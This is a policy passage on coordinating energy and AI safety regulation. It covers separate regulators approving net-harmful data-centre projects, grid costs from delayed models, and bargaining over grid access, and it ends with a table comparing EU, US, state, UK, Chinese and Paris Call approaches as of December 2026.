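Regulators that decide separately can approve a project that society should reject. Suppose a project has benefits of 100, energy and pollution costs of 60, and an expected loss from catastrophe of 60. An energy regulator that compares the benefits with the energy and pollution costs finds a net gain of 40. A safety regulator that compares the same benefits with the expected loss also finds a net gain of 40. Both approve the project, although it makes society worse off by 20, because each counts all the benefits but only half the costs.

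Safety decisions can also raise electricity bills. If the government delays the models that a new data centre was going to run, other customers may have to pay for power lines that were built for the centre and are going unused. A utility commission can protect those customers by requiring the data centre to pay a minimum bill, but it is less likely to do so if nobody has told it that a delay is possible.

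Governments also lose bargaining power when separate bodies decide on grid connections and AI safety. A developer might gain billions of dollars from connecting a site to the grid two years sooner. A government that controlled both decisions could offer the earlier connection in return for independent safety tests, but a utility commission usually has no legal authority to do so. The terms of such deals would need to be published, because officials could otherwise use electricity to reward friendly companies. Critics fear that officials could use early access to models in the same way.

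There are good reasons to keep most energy and AI safety regulation separate. A data centre may run for 20 years and host dozens of generations of models, so nobody can judge the safety of those models when approving the building. Utility commissioners know little about biological weapons, and AI testers know little about electrical transformers. Ordinary chat also uses too little energy to change the decision. A single regulator would be slow and probably bad at both jobs. The agencies would only need to share forecasts and warn one another about possible delays, with one office adding up all the costs of the largest projects.

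The table compares the approaches as they stood in early December 2026.

| Approach | What counts as a benefit | What counts as a harm | Who must prove their case | What triggers action | Energy in the same process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Innovation and wider use, considered when writing the law | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The provider justifies its own limits; the Commission must show a breach | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Providers record it, but other laws govern it |
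| United States, federal | Innovation, national strength and better cyber defence | Mainly cyberattacks and other threats to national security | Unclear; in June 2026 Anthropic lost access before seeing detailed evidence | A classified hacking benchmark, or a decision about one company | No |
| California and New York | Continued innovation, with no test for each model | Mass casualties or very costly damage | The developer publishes its safety plan; the state must show a breach | Computation and revenue limits, then serious incidents | No |
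| United Kingdom | Healthcare, jobs, growth and science | Loss of control, misuse and cyberattacks | Nobody has a legal duty to prove safety | A company's choice to share its model | No |
| China | Rapid adoption across the economy | Mostly prohibited content, with catastrophic risk in guidance | The company, before public launch | Launch of a service that could influence public opinion | Together with adoption, but separate from safety |
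| *Paris Call* | Safe and secure use of AI | Serious incidents, with no common limit on risk | Nobody; signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" | Serious incidents, through shared alerts | No |
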